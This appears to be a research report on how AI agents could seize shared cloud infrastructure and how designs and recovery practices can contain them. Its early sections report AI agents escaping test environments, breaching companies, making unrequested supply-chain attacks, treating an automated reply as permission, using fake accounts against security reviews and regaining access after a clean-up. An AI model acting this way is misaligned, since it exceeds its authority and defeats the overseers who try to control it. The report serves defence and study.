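On 25 October an AI hacking tool called ARTEX first got into WorkOS, a company that supplies login services to other software companies. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that a security researcher was testing the tool and told WorkOS that it had left its test environment by accident. By the time an employee noticed unusually heavy use on 30 October, the tool had finished copying customers' contact details and parts of their support conversations. WorkOS found that the intrusion had affected only its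 sales and support systems. As in the 2023 Okta breach, the intruder got information about a login service's customers without taking control of the service itself.

In another October case, people directed the agents. The security company Cathedral was testing Anthropic's defences under an official programme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин*, Cathedral spent several days trying to breach Anthropic's own software before turning to outside services that Anthropic used for sales, staffing and administration. Its AI agents then reached internal messages and meeting transcripts in under 12 hours. They didn't get direct access to model weights, source code or users' conversations.

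The list of known cases is probably incomplete. The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026) reports that AI models under test entered several Indian organisations' systems and read confidential records. The organisations learned of the intrusions only because the AI companies reported them, which a criminal using the same models would have no reason to do.

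In late November an attack that used AI disrupted online services for millions of people who receive British state benefits, and many of those services were still unavailable on the fifth day. The government hadn't yet said who was responsible, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, so the attack isn't evidence that an AI system can carry out such an attack alone.

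### Tests on simulated networks

AISI's simulated networks give a better idea of how often an attack succeeds. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps to take over a small, weakly defended company network, and a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in April Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts in May, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. AISI says its standard practice in cyber tests at the time was to switch off the developers' classifiers.

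On 1 December AISI published results from a harder network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no route deliberately left open by its designers. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra gained control in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

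GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per run. At that price, the 29 attempts in the earlier calculation, which gave an attacker a better-than-even chance against ten small suppliers, would cost about $4,900. But the network was much easier to attack than a real supplier. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and that no person or AI system was responding to the attack. The network had no cloud identity provider, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The models had no internet connection, however, so they couldn't look for help online.

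An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He still thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation using current commercial software and hardware, supports his caution. The model improved on easy, medium and hard tasks but solved none in the hardest category.

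All of these tests measured whether models could attack permitted targets. In September AISI also measured how often models attacked targets outside their instructions. It ran the tests on a simulated internet with the models' classifiers switched off. GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, which puts malicious code into software that others use, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

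Help Net Security doesn't give the number of runs. The two percentages would fit 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each. If so, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 43% for GPT-6 Astra and from 2% to 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even after recognising that the reply was probably automated. After AISI clarified the limits in the instructions, the model still occasionally completed an attack. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. But the July incident shows that at least one other model, Mythos 5, would attempt such an attack on real people.

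### From entry to lasting control

To seize shared infrastructure, an attacker has to complete four steps. The first is entry, which means getting into a system. The second is valid authority, which means obtaining permissions that the system accepts as genuine. The third is wide reach, the ability to direct many of the machines or customers that depend on the system. The last is control that survives a response, the ability to keep the system once its owners try to recover it.

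| Rung | Real systems | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | shown repeatedly | shown |
| Valid authority | shown at Hugging Face and OpenAI | shown |
| Wide reach | shown only on a small scale | partly shown |
| Control that survives a response | not shown | hardly tested |

The evidence about valid authority matters most for this report's hypothesis. The cloud outages provided almost no evidence of whether an outsider could obtain it, but the agents at Hugging Face started as outsiders and obtained working production credentials within days. At OpenAI, they could create new credentials themselves.

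Wide reach is harder to judge. Control of 41 servers is considerable reach inside one company, but to reach further, a captor of Hugging Face would also need to change what its users download. The agents might have been close to that, since they had administrator-level access to several clusters. However, the people who run a site's servers don't necessarily have permission to change its published files. The best evidence from real systems that an AI system's code can spread to other organisations is the 15 machines that ran Mythos 5's package. GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks got malicious code into shared software, but the 29.2% figure covers only completed attacks, not the number of machines they would have reached.

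These systems came closest to lasting control inside OpenAI. On 5 July its security staff opened an incident over an internal service that the agents had overloaded. The staff removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service, which erased the agents' message board. By 8 July the agents had a new board and had regained internet access, and OpenAI didn't detect their further activity until 19 July.

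This is weak evidence that an AI system can survive a response, because the leaders of the first clean-up didn't know about the message board. The agents also found new ways in rather than keeping the access they had. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the test runs and quarantined the research model's weights, which it could do because it was running the agents itself.

Hugging Face had no way to switch the agents off but still shut them out within about two days. An attacker who ran an open-weight model on their own machines could keep sending new agents after the first ones were shut out. Help Net Security reports that open models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, and that the National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

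The simulations provide little evidence about whether any of these models could resist a competent response. GPT-6 Astra used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, a small example of resisting defenders, but nobody was defending Zero Energy while the models attacked it. Mathur reports that the next version will have stronger isolation between parts of the network and will test models that start outside it as well as inside. That should give better evidence about whether models can break in, but testing whether they can keep control would also require defenders who try to take the network back.

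## Designs that limit how far one compromise spreads

An intruder, whether a person or an AI agent, can do far more harm from one machine if it gives access to all the others. Cloud companies have several ways to confine a problem to one part of a system, but most were developed to contain accidents. They usually work only if the owners still control the system that sends commands to each part. An intruder who takes over that system can often send the same command to every part.

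### Cells

A cell is a complete, separate copy of a service that handles only some of its customers. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* compares cells to a ship's watertight compartments and says AWS has used them for more than a decade.

Suppose the software company that serves the hospital group divides its 400 customers among ten cells of 40, each with its own web servers and database. When the hospital sends a referral letter, a small program called a router looks up the hospital's customer number and passes the letter to the right cell. If a bad update or a malformed request crashes one cell, the 360 customers in the other cells can keep using the software.

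Smaller cells limit damage better but cost more to run. With a hundred cells, a crash would affect only four customers. But if every cell keeps two spare machines, ten cells need 20 spares and a hundred need 200. A cell must also be big enough for the largest customer, and staff need special tools to manage so many copies.

AWS warns that links between cells, such as a common database, can quickly remove the benefit of separating them. A request that passes through several services can also cross cell boundaries. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* considers services that each run in three zones, one of which is faulty. If each service picks a zone at random, a request through two services avoids the faulty zone with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. For three services, the probability is 8/27, or about 30%. If requests stay in the zone where they start, it is 2/3 however many services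 they use. By the same calculation, someone who controlled one zone could tamper with about 70% of requests through three services if zones were picked at random, but only a third if requests stayed in their starting zones.

All the cells also share the router, which AWS describes as a single point of failure and advises keeping as simple as possible, and which could also be a single point of seizure. AWS recommends a list of exceptions that sends chosen customers to a particular cell, for example to test the cell or to isolate a troublesome customer. A captor who could edit that list might send the hospital's new letters to a cell they already controlled. The hospital's older records would stay in their original cell unless the captor could also use the control plane, which moves customers' data between cells.

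### Shuffle sharding

Shuffle sharding gives each customer its own combination of machines. It can limit the damage one customer does without running a complete copy of the service for each group of customers. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* explains the method using an example with eight machines.

Suppose first that the eight machines form four fixed pairs, and each customer uses one pair. A customer whose requests crash every machine that handles them takes down its own pair, and with it a quarter of all customers. But there are (8 × 7) / 2 = 28 ways to choose two machines from eight. If the company spreads its customers evenly over all 28 pairs, a harmful customer on machines 1 and 4 still crashes two machines, with these effects:

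| Machines shared with the harmful customer | Pairs | Share of customers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 3.6% | lose all service |
| One | 12 | 43% | lose one of their two machines |
| Neither | 15 | 54% | none |

The 43% keep their service only if their software tries the other machine when one doesn't answer and that machine can handle the extra work. AWS built the method into Route 53, its domain name service, to withstand floods of hostile traffic. Each customer's domain gets four of 2,048 virtual servers, which allows about 730 billion combinations. AWS also ensures that no two domains share more than two servers.

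Shuffle sharding can make capture worse. Suppose a customer finds a flaw that gives it control of the two machines it uses, out of eight. With fixed pairs, it could tamper with requests from a quarter of customers. With shuffled pairs, 13 of the 28 possible pairs include at least one captured machine, so it could tamper with some requests from 46% of customers. Retrying on another machine doesn't protect those customers, because a captured machine still answers. This matters less in a large system. With Route 53's numbers, control of one customer's four servers would affect about 0.8% of domains, compared with 0.2% with fixed groups of four.

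### Static stability

A service has static stability if it keeps working, without having to change anything, when something it depends on fails. The control plane sends settings to the machines in the data plane, and each machine keeps a copy. If the control plane stops, the machines continue with the settings they have. This is why machines already running at AWS stayed healthy in October 2025 while customers couldn't start new ones.

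The main cost is spare capacity, because the owners can't count on adding machines during a failure. Suppose a service needs 100 machines at its busiest and uses three zones. To survive the loss of any one zone, the other two must have 100 machines between them, so each zone needs 50 and the service needs 150. AWS gives the same figure of 50% extra for its own services.

Static stability fails if the saved settings expire, so short-lived credentials work against it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how this happened to its Redshift databases. Some machines' credentials expired during the outage, and an automated system tried to replace the machines. It couldn't start new ones, so the databases became unavailable. AWS restored the last of them more than 28 hours after the outage began.

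A recovery plan can also depend on a control plane without its owner noticing. According to AWS re:Post, AWS's question-and-answer site, several services need a control plane in Northern Virginia to create new domain name records. The site advises customers to set up in advance everything they would need in an emergency.

Static stability lets the owners disconnect a captured control plane while the service keeps running, so they don't have to choose between a service the captor controls and no service at all. But they need to know that the settings already on the machines are good. If the captor changed them before the disconnection, the machines will keep following the captor's instructions. Disconnected machines also won't receive the owners' corrections. For instance, a server that has lost contact with AWS's control plane doesn't receive new firewall rules, so it might keep accepting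 connections that the owners have since forbidden.

After two outages in October 2025, Microsoft gave some of its own essential services a separate group of servers that runs on day-old settings. This could give staff a day to notice a hostile change before it reached the backup servers, unless the captor could also shorten the delay.

### Staged release

A staged release sends a change to a small group of machines, waits to see whether anything goes wrong, and then widens to larger groups. Monitoring software usually watches for errors and delays, and stops or reverses the release if they rise too far. CrowdStrike's faulty settings of July 2024 went to everyone at once and affected 8.5 million devices. A first wave of 1% would have been

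8,500,000 × 0.01 = 85,000 devices.

Those devices would still have crashed, but the company could have stopped before the other 8.4 million did.

The two outages that led Microsoft to set up its backup happened at Azure Front Door, its content network, which already used staged releases. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) explain in *Azure Front Door* that on 7 October a defect in the control plane produced faulty settings, which the protection system blocked. On 9 October engineers cleaned up the leftover data by hand and bypassed that system. The faulty settings spread and crashed servers, mainly in Europe and Africa.

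On 29 October, faulty new settings passed every health check without anyone bypassing a safeguard. The checks missed the fault because the servers crashed only later, while clearing out old settings in the background. By then the release had reached the whole network and replaced the "last known good" copy, which Microsoft keeps for undoing a bad change. The outage affected every application on the network. Recovery took about four and a half hours because another defect had made servers discard their saved settings, and they had to rebuild the settings for hundreds of thousands of customers.

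Microsoft then blocked customers from changing their settings for a week while it added safeguards. Servers now finish processing new settings before they report success, so a fault of this kind should show within ten seconds. Each server also has a "Food Taster", an isolated process that loads new settings before the processes that handle customers' traffic do. When engineers fed it faulty settings in a January 2026 drill, it crashed as intended, the update stopped within about five seconds, and customers noticed nothing, according to Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Azure Front Door*.

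These safeguards slow down changes. Before the outages, a customer's change took five to ten minutes to reach the whole network, which is normal for the industry. Afterwards it took about 45 minutes, and by March 2026 about 20. That is a long wait for a customer who is trying to block an attack. Microsoft takes longer over changes that are less urgent to customers. It tests updates to its lists of known threats for more than 12 hours during their release, and releases new versions of its own software over two to three weeks.

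Before its 2025 outages, Cloudflare released new software in stages, but not new settings. InfoQ (2026) notes that the outages of 18 November and 5 December both followed settings changes that went out almost instantly. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) says the December outage affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. By May 2026 Cloudflare had built a shared system, Snapstone, that releases settings in stages. If a server can't read its new settings, it keeps the old ones. Cloudflare has also divided the service that runs customers' programs into independent copies, and it updates the copy for non-paying customers first.

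Releasing an update in stages protects against malicious code only if the harm shows before the rollout ends. Suppose a release goes to 1% of machines, then 10%, then 50%, then all of them, with a day between stages. It reaches every machine after three days, so code that lies dormant for four days passes every check. The malicious code in SolarWinds' updates stayed dormant for about two weeks. A longer rollout gives experts more time to inspect the code, but the attacker can also make the code stay dormant longer.

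Code that acts on only a few machines may not need to wait. If an attacker wants ten particular machines out of 8.5 million, and the first wave is a random 1%, the chance that it includes none of them is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If the first wave goes to non-paying customers and the targets belong to banks, the chance is close to 100%. Even if the wave included a target, health checks could miss a few altered answers.

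### Approval by several people or systems

Divided authority means that no one person or program can carry out a consequential command alone. Someone proposes the command, others review and approve it, and the system checks the approvals before executing it. The owners have to decide how many approvals to require, because a stricter rule that makes seizure harder can also make emergency repairs harder.

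Suppose a captor has a 5% chance over a year of gaining each administrator's approval by theft, deception or bribery. Suppose also that each administrator has a 10% chance of being unreachable in an emergency, and that all these chances are independent.

| Approvals required | Chance that a captor can approve a command | Chance that the owners can't approve one in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 23% | 0.001% |
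| Both of two | 0.25% | 19% |
| Any two of five | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.9% |

Requiring three of five does well on both measures. Requiring both of two is nearly as safe against a captor, but would leave the owners unable to act in almost 20% of emergencies.

The result depends heavily on the administrators being independent. If all five log in through one identity provider, and a captor has a 1% chance of taking over that provider, the captor's chance under the three-of-five rule rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. If the deployment system counts the approvals, someone who captures that system can skip the count. With threshold signing, each machine that receives the command can instead check the signatures itself.

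Most companies also keep a way to bypass their normal checks in an emergency. Azure Front Door's engineers used one on 9 October, and Microsoft has since required even manual clean-ups to go through the same stages as other changes.

Cloudflare protects its own tools with its own login products, so an outage could lock out the engineers who had to repair it. Only a handful of people had emergency access, and only to a few tools. Cloudflare therefore built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 important services, gave more people emergency access, and held a drill with more than 200 people in April 2026.

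Giving more people emergency access should shorten outages, but it may also give a captor more people to deceive. Under the table's assumptions, if any one person can act alone, the captor's chance of success is 23% with five people and 64% with twenty. Wider access is much safer if each use still needs a second person's approval.

A program can be one of the approvers of a code change. Cloudflare now has AI systems compare all its code with written rules, many drawn from past failures, and a person must give anything they flag an extra review. This should catch repeats of known mistakes, but a malicious change that followed all the rules would not trigger the extra review.

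### Why containing accidents may not contain capture

If the software company's deployment system installs a faulty update in one of the ten cells, detects the errors and stops, the update harms only 40 customers. Someone who captured the deployment system could make it continue despite errors, include every customer in the first wave, or mark failed health checks as passed.

In AWS's guidance, the control plane creates, updates, moves and removes cells. If one deployment system can change every cell, isolation between cells contains a fault in one of them but not an instruction sent to all of them. Someone who seized that system could reach every cell, whether there were ten or a thousand, so the number of independently controlled deployment systems matters more than the number of cells.

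Measures against accidents can increase what someone gains by seizing a system. Snapstone makes Cloudflare's releases safer by bringing many kinds of settings into one system, but anyone who seized it might be able to change all of those settings, depending on what the servers check independently.

The response to the 2025 outage also suggests how far some controls extend. AWS switched off DynamoDB's address-management automation in every region, not only in Northern Virginia. That was sensible, since the same fault could have occurred elsewhere. AWS doesn't say how many commands or approvals this took, so it doesn't prove that one person could do it.

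To keep someone who seizes part of its infrastructure from seizing the rest, a company has to separate the means of controlling its machines as well as the machines themselves. The table shows what each further separation adds.

| What each cell has of its own | What it helps to contain | What could still reach every cell |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and data | a break-in at one machine | shared keys, administrators or deployment system |
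| Signing keys | theft of one cell's key | an administrator or system that can use all the keys |
| Administrators | a dishonest or deceived administrator | a shared deployment system |
| Deployment system | capture of one deployment system | malicious code in an update that every cell accepts |

Suppose a captor has a 2% chance of taking over any given deployment system in a year. If one system serves all ten cells, the captor has a 2% chance of controlling every customer. If each cell has its own system and the chances are independent, the captor has an 18% chance of controlling at least one cell, but only about a 1 in 80 million chance of controlling six or more. The average share of customers affected is 2% either way.

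But if all ten systems kept their keys in one store, and a captor had a 1% chance of breaking into it, the chance of losing every cell would be at least 1%. Paying for ten deployment systems would then only halve the company's risk of a complete seizure.

Full separation, with a three-of-five rule in every cell, would take 50 administrators instead of five, and ten teams would have to approve each urgent fix. A company could instead put its cells into three groups, each with its own keys, administrators and deployment system. It would then need 15 administrators, and anyone who seized one deployment system could reach about a third of customers.

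Cloud providers have adopted parts of this approach. AWS encourages customers to put each cell in a separate account, which could stop a thief with one account's login from reaching the next cell. For its basic computing service, AWS installs new software in different zones of a region on different days. Microsoft (2026) says the management layer of its Azure cloud is moving towards full regional isolation, and it planned to divide Azure Front Door into small cells by June 2026. The companies present these changes mainly as ways to improve reliability. In these sources, neither company describes giving every cell its own signing keys and administrators, so the sources are good evidence that providers separate machines but much weaker evidence that they separate control.

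Some limits protect against both accidents and seizure if the machines enforce them. After the 2025 outage, AWS planned to cap how much capacity a single load balancer could take out of service when health checks failed. Similarly, a cell could refuse any release until another cell had signed a statement that it had run the release for a day. If the cells updated in sequence, someone who captured the deployment system would need nine days to get from the first cell to the tenth. The same delay would apply to urgent security fixes, so the owners would want an exception. A captor would look for that exception too, so it should require approval from several people, and each cell should check their signatures itself.

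## Detecting a seizure and taking control back

Separate cells and staged releases can slow a captor down, but the owners still have to take the system back. They have to notice the intrusion, decide who still has authority, cut off stolen access, rebuild from a copy they know is clean, and reconnect the parts. Each step is much harder if the people doing it depend on the system they are trying to recover.

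### Two companies that had to rebuild

On 27 June 2017 the NotPetya malware hit Maersk, a Danish shipping company that handles about a fifth of world trade. The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* explains that attackers had seized the update mechanism of M.E.Doc, the standard accounting package for firms doing business in Ukraine. The malware crippled Maersk's network within seven minutes and did most of its damage within an hour. The US and British governments later blamed Russia (Meyer, 2018, *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’*).

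After the NotPetya attack, Maersk had to install 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications, and did so in ten days, its chairman said (ITPro, *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*). He thought this would normally take at least six months, according to CIO Dive.

The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) suffered a ransomware attack in late August 2025. A loose group of cybercriminals first claimed it, but The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026) reports that investigators now see Russian involvement. In its November results, JLR (2025) said it first responded by shutting down all its systems worldwide.

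| | Maersk, 2017 | JLR, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who stopped the systems | the malware | JLR itself |
| Recovery time | 10 days to reinstall the infrastructure | 36 days from announcement to first restart, about 10 weeks to normal production |
| Effect on business | 20% less volume during the rebuild | car production stopped |
| Cost the company reported | $250–300 million | £260 million by the end of 2025 |

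Maersk's recovery time covers reinstalling computers, while JLR's covers getting factories back to work, so the figures don't show that Maersk did better. JLR's cost figure includes only expenses it attributed directly to the attack. JLR (2026) reported a 20.9% fall in revenue for the full year, but tariffs, weak sales in China and the planned end of older Jaguar models also contributed.

NotPetya destroyed data without giving anyone the power to run Maersk's business. Maersk's recovery is therefore good evidence about how long rebuilding takes, but weak evidence about taking a system back from an attacker who resists.

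### Noticing the intrusion

Maersk's head of cybersecurity compliance recalled that laptops began restarting sporadically, which didn't look like an attack at first (Palmer 2019, *Ransomware*). Soon whole rows of screens went black and the attack was obvious. Someone who seizes a system in order to steer it would try to avoid such visible failures.

If the hospital group's software company runs its monitoring in the same cloud account as its service, someone who seizes that account can switch off the alerts and delete the records behind them. The company could send a copy of its records to a separate account where its own administrators can't delete them. That person might still stop new records from arriving, but the gap would be a warning.

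The hospital can also test the service from outside. Shelby suggests checking a model against a challenge set, a collection of inputs with known correct answers. If a captor sends a random 5% of urgent letters to the routine pile, 20 urgent test letters a day have a 64% chance of exposing this on the first day and a 99.9% chance within a week. The test would fail if the captor altered only letters about a condition that wasn't in the set, or could recognise the test letters.

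### Deciding who has authority

After a seizure, an engineer may get a message that appears to come from the chief executive, asking her to restore an administrator's account. If the captor controls the company's email and chat, they could have forged the message, and they could also forge the reply when she asks for confirmation. They could also read any messages in which staff discuss the recovery plan.

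NotPetya disabled Maersk's internet phones, so staff turned to WhatsApp groups, which still worked because they didn't run on Maersk's machines. But someone who had seized AI infrastructure could set up a group in a manager's name, so staff need to have exchanged numbers beforehand.

JLR confirmed its employees' identities face to face. Palmer (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that JLR's security chief at the time made more than 30,000 employees reset their passwords in person. A reset link sent by email would have reached whoever controlled the mailbox. At five minutes each, 30,000 resets would take 2,500 hours, or more than six eight-hour days with 50 desks.

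A cloud company can't meet millions of customers in person, so it would need another way to recognise them. For example, it could keep a list of each customer's authorised people. The list would need to be outside the company's normal login system, because emergency accounts rely on that system too.

### Cutting off stolen access

NotPetya left Maersk almost no time to deliberate. If it had destroyed the 45,000 PCs at an even rate over an hour, Maersk would have lost 7,500 of them during a ten-minute meeting. Someone therefore needs to be authorized in advance to disconnect the network. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that automatic limits can also act on a warning before anyone understands the problem. But a false alarm would then stop the service, and an attacker might set one off deliberately.

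Acting too early against a quiet captor can be a mistake, because cancelling one stolen password warns the captor, who may have others. OpenAI's first clean-up in July 2026 removed some exposed credentials, but its agents were back online within three days. Owners would do better to find every route in and close them all at once, although the captor stays in control while they search.

### When one supplier can act for everyone

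Centralisation helps most at this stage. Microsoft fixed the Entra flaw for every customer in three days, and Salesforce and Salesloft cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens in one day. But cancelling the tokens could not undo the theft, because the thieves had finished exporting data two days earlier.

If a stolen credential exposed 10,000 firms, a central supplier might cancel it for all of them in four hours. If each firm had to cancel it itself, and half of those still exposed did so each week, the average firm would be exposed for about 242 hours, or 60 times as long. After 30 days, 5% of the firms would still be exposed.

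A captured supplier may be unable to make the repair at all. The captor could cancel the owners' credentials instead of the stolen ones, or keep the corrected software from going out. If this delays the repair by 30 days, or 720 hours, in a share p of incidents, the average exposure with a central supplier is

4(1 − p) + 720p hours.

This equals 242 hours when p is about one third, so the central supplier is better on average if captors block the repair in less than about a third of incidents. But when they do block it, all 10,000 firms stay exposed for the whole month, whereas separate firms would have been recovering one by one.

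Central repair also works only if machines can still receive it. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty settings quickly, but many machines that had already crashed stayed offline for days. A supplier should therefore be able to revoke access and send corrections through a system with its own keys, administrators and network connection. That system would be worth seizing too, so it should be able to cancel permissions but not grant them, which would let someone who seized it stop the service without gaining control of it.

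### Rebuilding from a clean copy

Maersk's hardest problem was Active Directory, the Microsoft software that controls who can use what on a company's network. NotPetya wiped almost all its online backups. One copy survived because a power cut had switched off a server in Maersk's Lagos office, and the company flew that server out with an escort.

BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory* cites a journalistic reconstruction that places the server in Ghana. The Daily Swig places it in Lagos, which is more likely because that account came from Maersk's own security chief, Andy Powell. Both accounts agree that the server was offline.

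Even with this copy, Maersk took nine days to restore the directory. Powell called that "not good enough" and said the target should be 24 hours.

Backups that stay connected protect a company from a fire in one office, but malware can reach them through the same connections that keep them up to date. If a company has 100 such copies and each is independently offline 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that all of them are online when an attack comes. Deliberately keeping one copy disconnected is much safer than relying on one of the 100 to be offline by chance.

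The new machines also have to be protected from reinfection. Deloitte's *UK Impact Report* describes how its consultants analyzed the malware to learn how to do this, and checked the security of more than 1,200 new servers in ten days.

NotPetya's damage was obvious, which made it easier to tell a good copy from a bad one. After a quiet seizure, recent backups may contain the captor's changes. The malicious SolarWinds updates went unnoticed for roughly eight months, and a company that keeps daily backups for 30 days would have no clean copy of a system altered that long ago. Keeping some copies for a year would help, but restoring everything from a nine-month-old copy would lose nine months of customers' records. The company could instead restore its programs and settings from the old copy and its records from a recent one, then check the records for tampering.

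### Reconnecting

JLR brought its systems back in stages. It restarted the systems it uses to sell cars to dealers, which brought in cash, and its parts warehouse, which kept customers' cars on the road. JLR (2025) announced that staff would return first to the engine plant in Wolverhampton, then to the car factories in Nitra and Solihull. Production was back to normal by mid-November, according to JLR (2026).

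The delay hurt other companies too. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), which rates the severity of cyber events, estimated that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. The figure was modelled in October, before production had fully recovered. JLR also brought forward a £500 million scheme to pay qualifying suppliers early, since a factory can't restart if its suppliers have run out of money.

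Reconnecting too soon can let the captor back in through a machine that nobody has cleaned. Owners can reduce this risk by reconnecting one group of machines at a time and watching each group before adding the next, but every day of watching prolongs the interruption.

### Why owners hesitate to switch off

Owners may suspect a seizure and still leave the system running. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an organisation can keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet lose effective control because it has no workable way to do without the system.

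Suppose that sorting letters without the model would harm two patients a day through delays, while a captured model would harm 20. Switching the model off then does less expected harm if the hospital thinks the probability of capture is above 10%, since 10% of 20 is two. If the hospital has kept enough trained staff to reduce the harm of a shutdown to 0.2 patients a day, the threshold falls to 1%. But if it has dismissed those staff and a shutdown would harm 25 patients a day, leaving the model on would do less harm that day even if the hospital were certain the model was captured.

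Dependence on the system therefore helps a captor, because the owners need more evidence before they act and the captor has more time in control while they gather it. Switching off late also does less good because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, stopping a system doesn't undo the effects of outputs that people or other systems have already acted on. An independent backup service makes a shutdown less disruptive, but extra copies of the captured system give the owners more to find and stop.

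The analysis is conceptual and doesn't measure how often owners hesitate. JLR is a counterexample, because it shut down everything at once even though this stopped its factories. However, JLR was shutting down its own business. A cloud provider might wait much longer, because it would be shutting down thousands of other organizations, including hospitals.

### Preparations that can be tested

A company can test an offline backup by restoring its directory onto empty machines with no connection to its network and comparing the time taken with Powell's 24 hours. It can test a second communication channel by calling everyone on a printed list at night and counting how many answer within half an hour. The channel has a fault if the list exists only on the company's own servers.

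Manual operation needs practice too. Maersk kept about 80% of its volume while working largely without computers, but BTW Media notes that several ports were still expanding their gate services three days after the attack. Staff had to check the contents of containers by hand, and some held medicines that could spoil.

Shelby argues that a manual fallback counts only if it has staff who can still do the work and practise it often enough. In one of his examples, a bank replaces its fixed rules for monitoring payments with an AI model and then scraps the rules. If no other method remains, the bank has no fallback, even if its plans list one. In another, a company's call centre could take over from its AI assistant, but the company may be tempted to cut the call centre's staff because the assistant works so well. A hospital could test its fallback by sorting letters without the model for a day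 and measuring the backlog. The equivalent test for machines such as buses and inverters is to run them with their remote link disconnected.

The most demanding test is a timed exercise of the whole recovery in which one team plays the captor. That team should be able to read the company's chat and cancel accounts, because otherwise the exercise is only practice for an ordinary outage.

The UK and EU resilience rules for financial firms require testing, but Shelby gives no figures for how many firms run or pass these tests. Cloudflare and Microsoft have described drills they held in 2026, but companies choose what to publish, so these examples can't show how often exercises fail.

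A single company's record also takes a long time to become convincing. A company that holds one exercise a year and passes ten in a row could still have a true chance of passing as low as 74%. To be 95% confident that the chance is at least 90%, it would need 29 passes in a row, or almost two and a half years of monthly exercises. Restoring one backup a week would reach 29 in under seven months, but would test only the restoration step.
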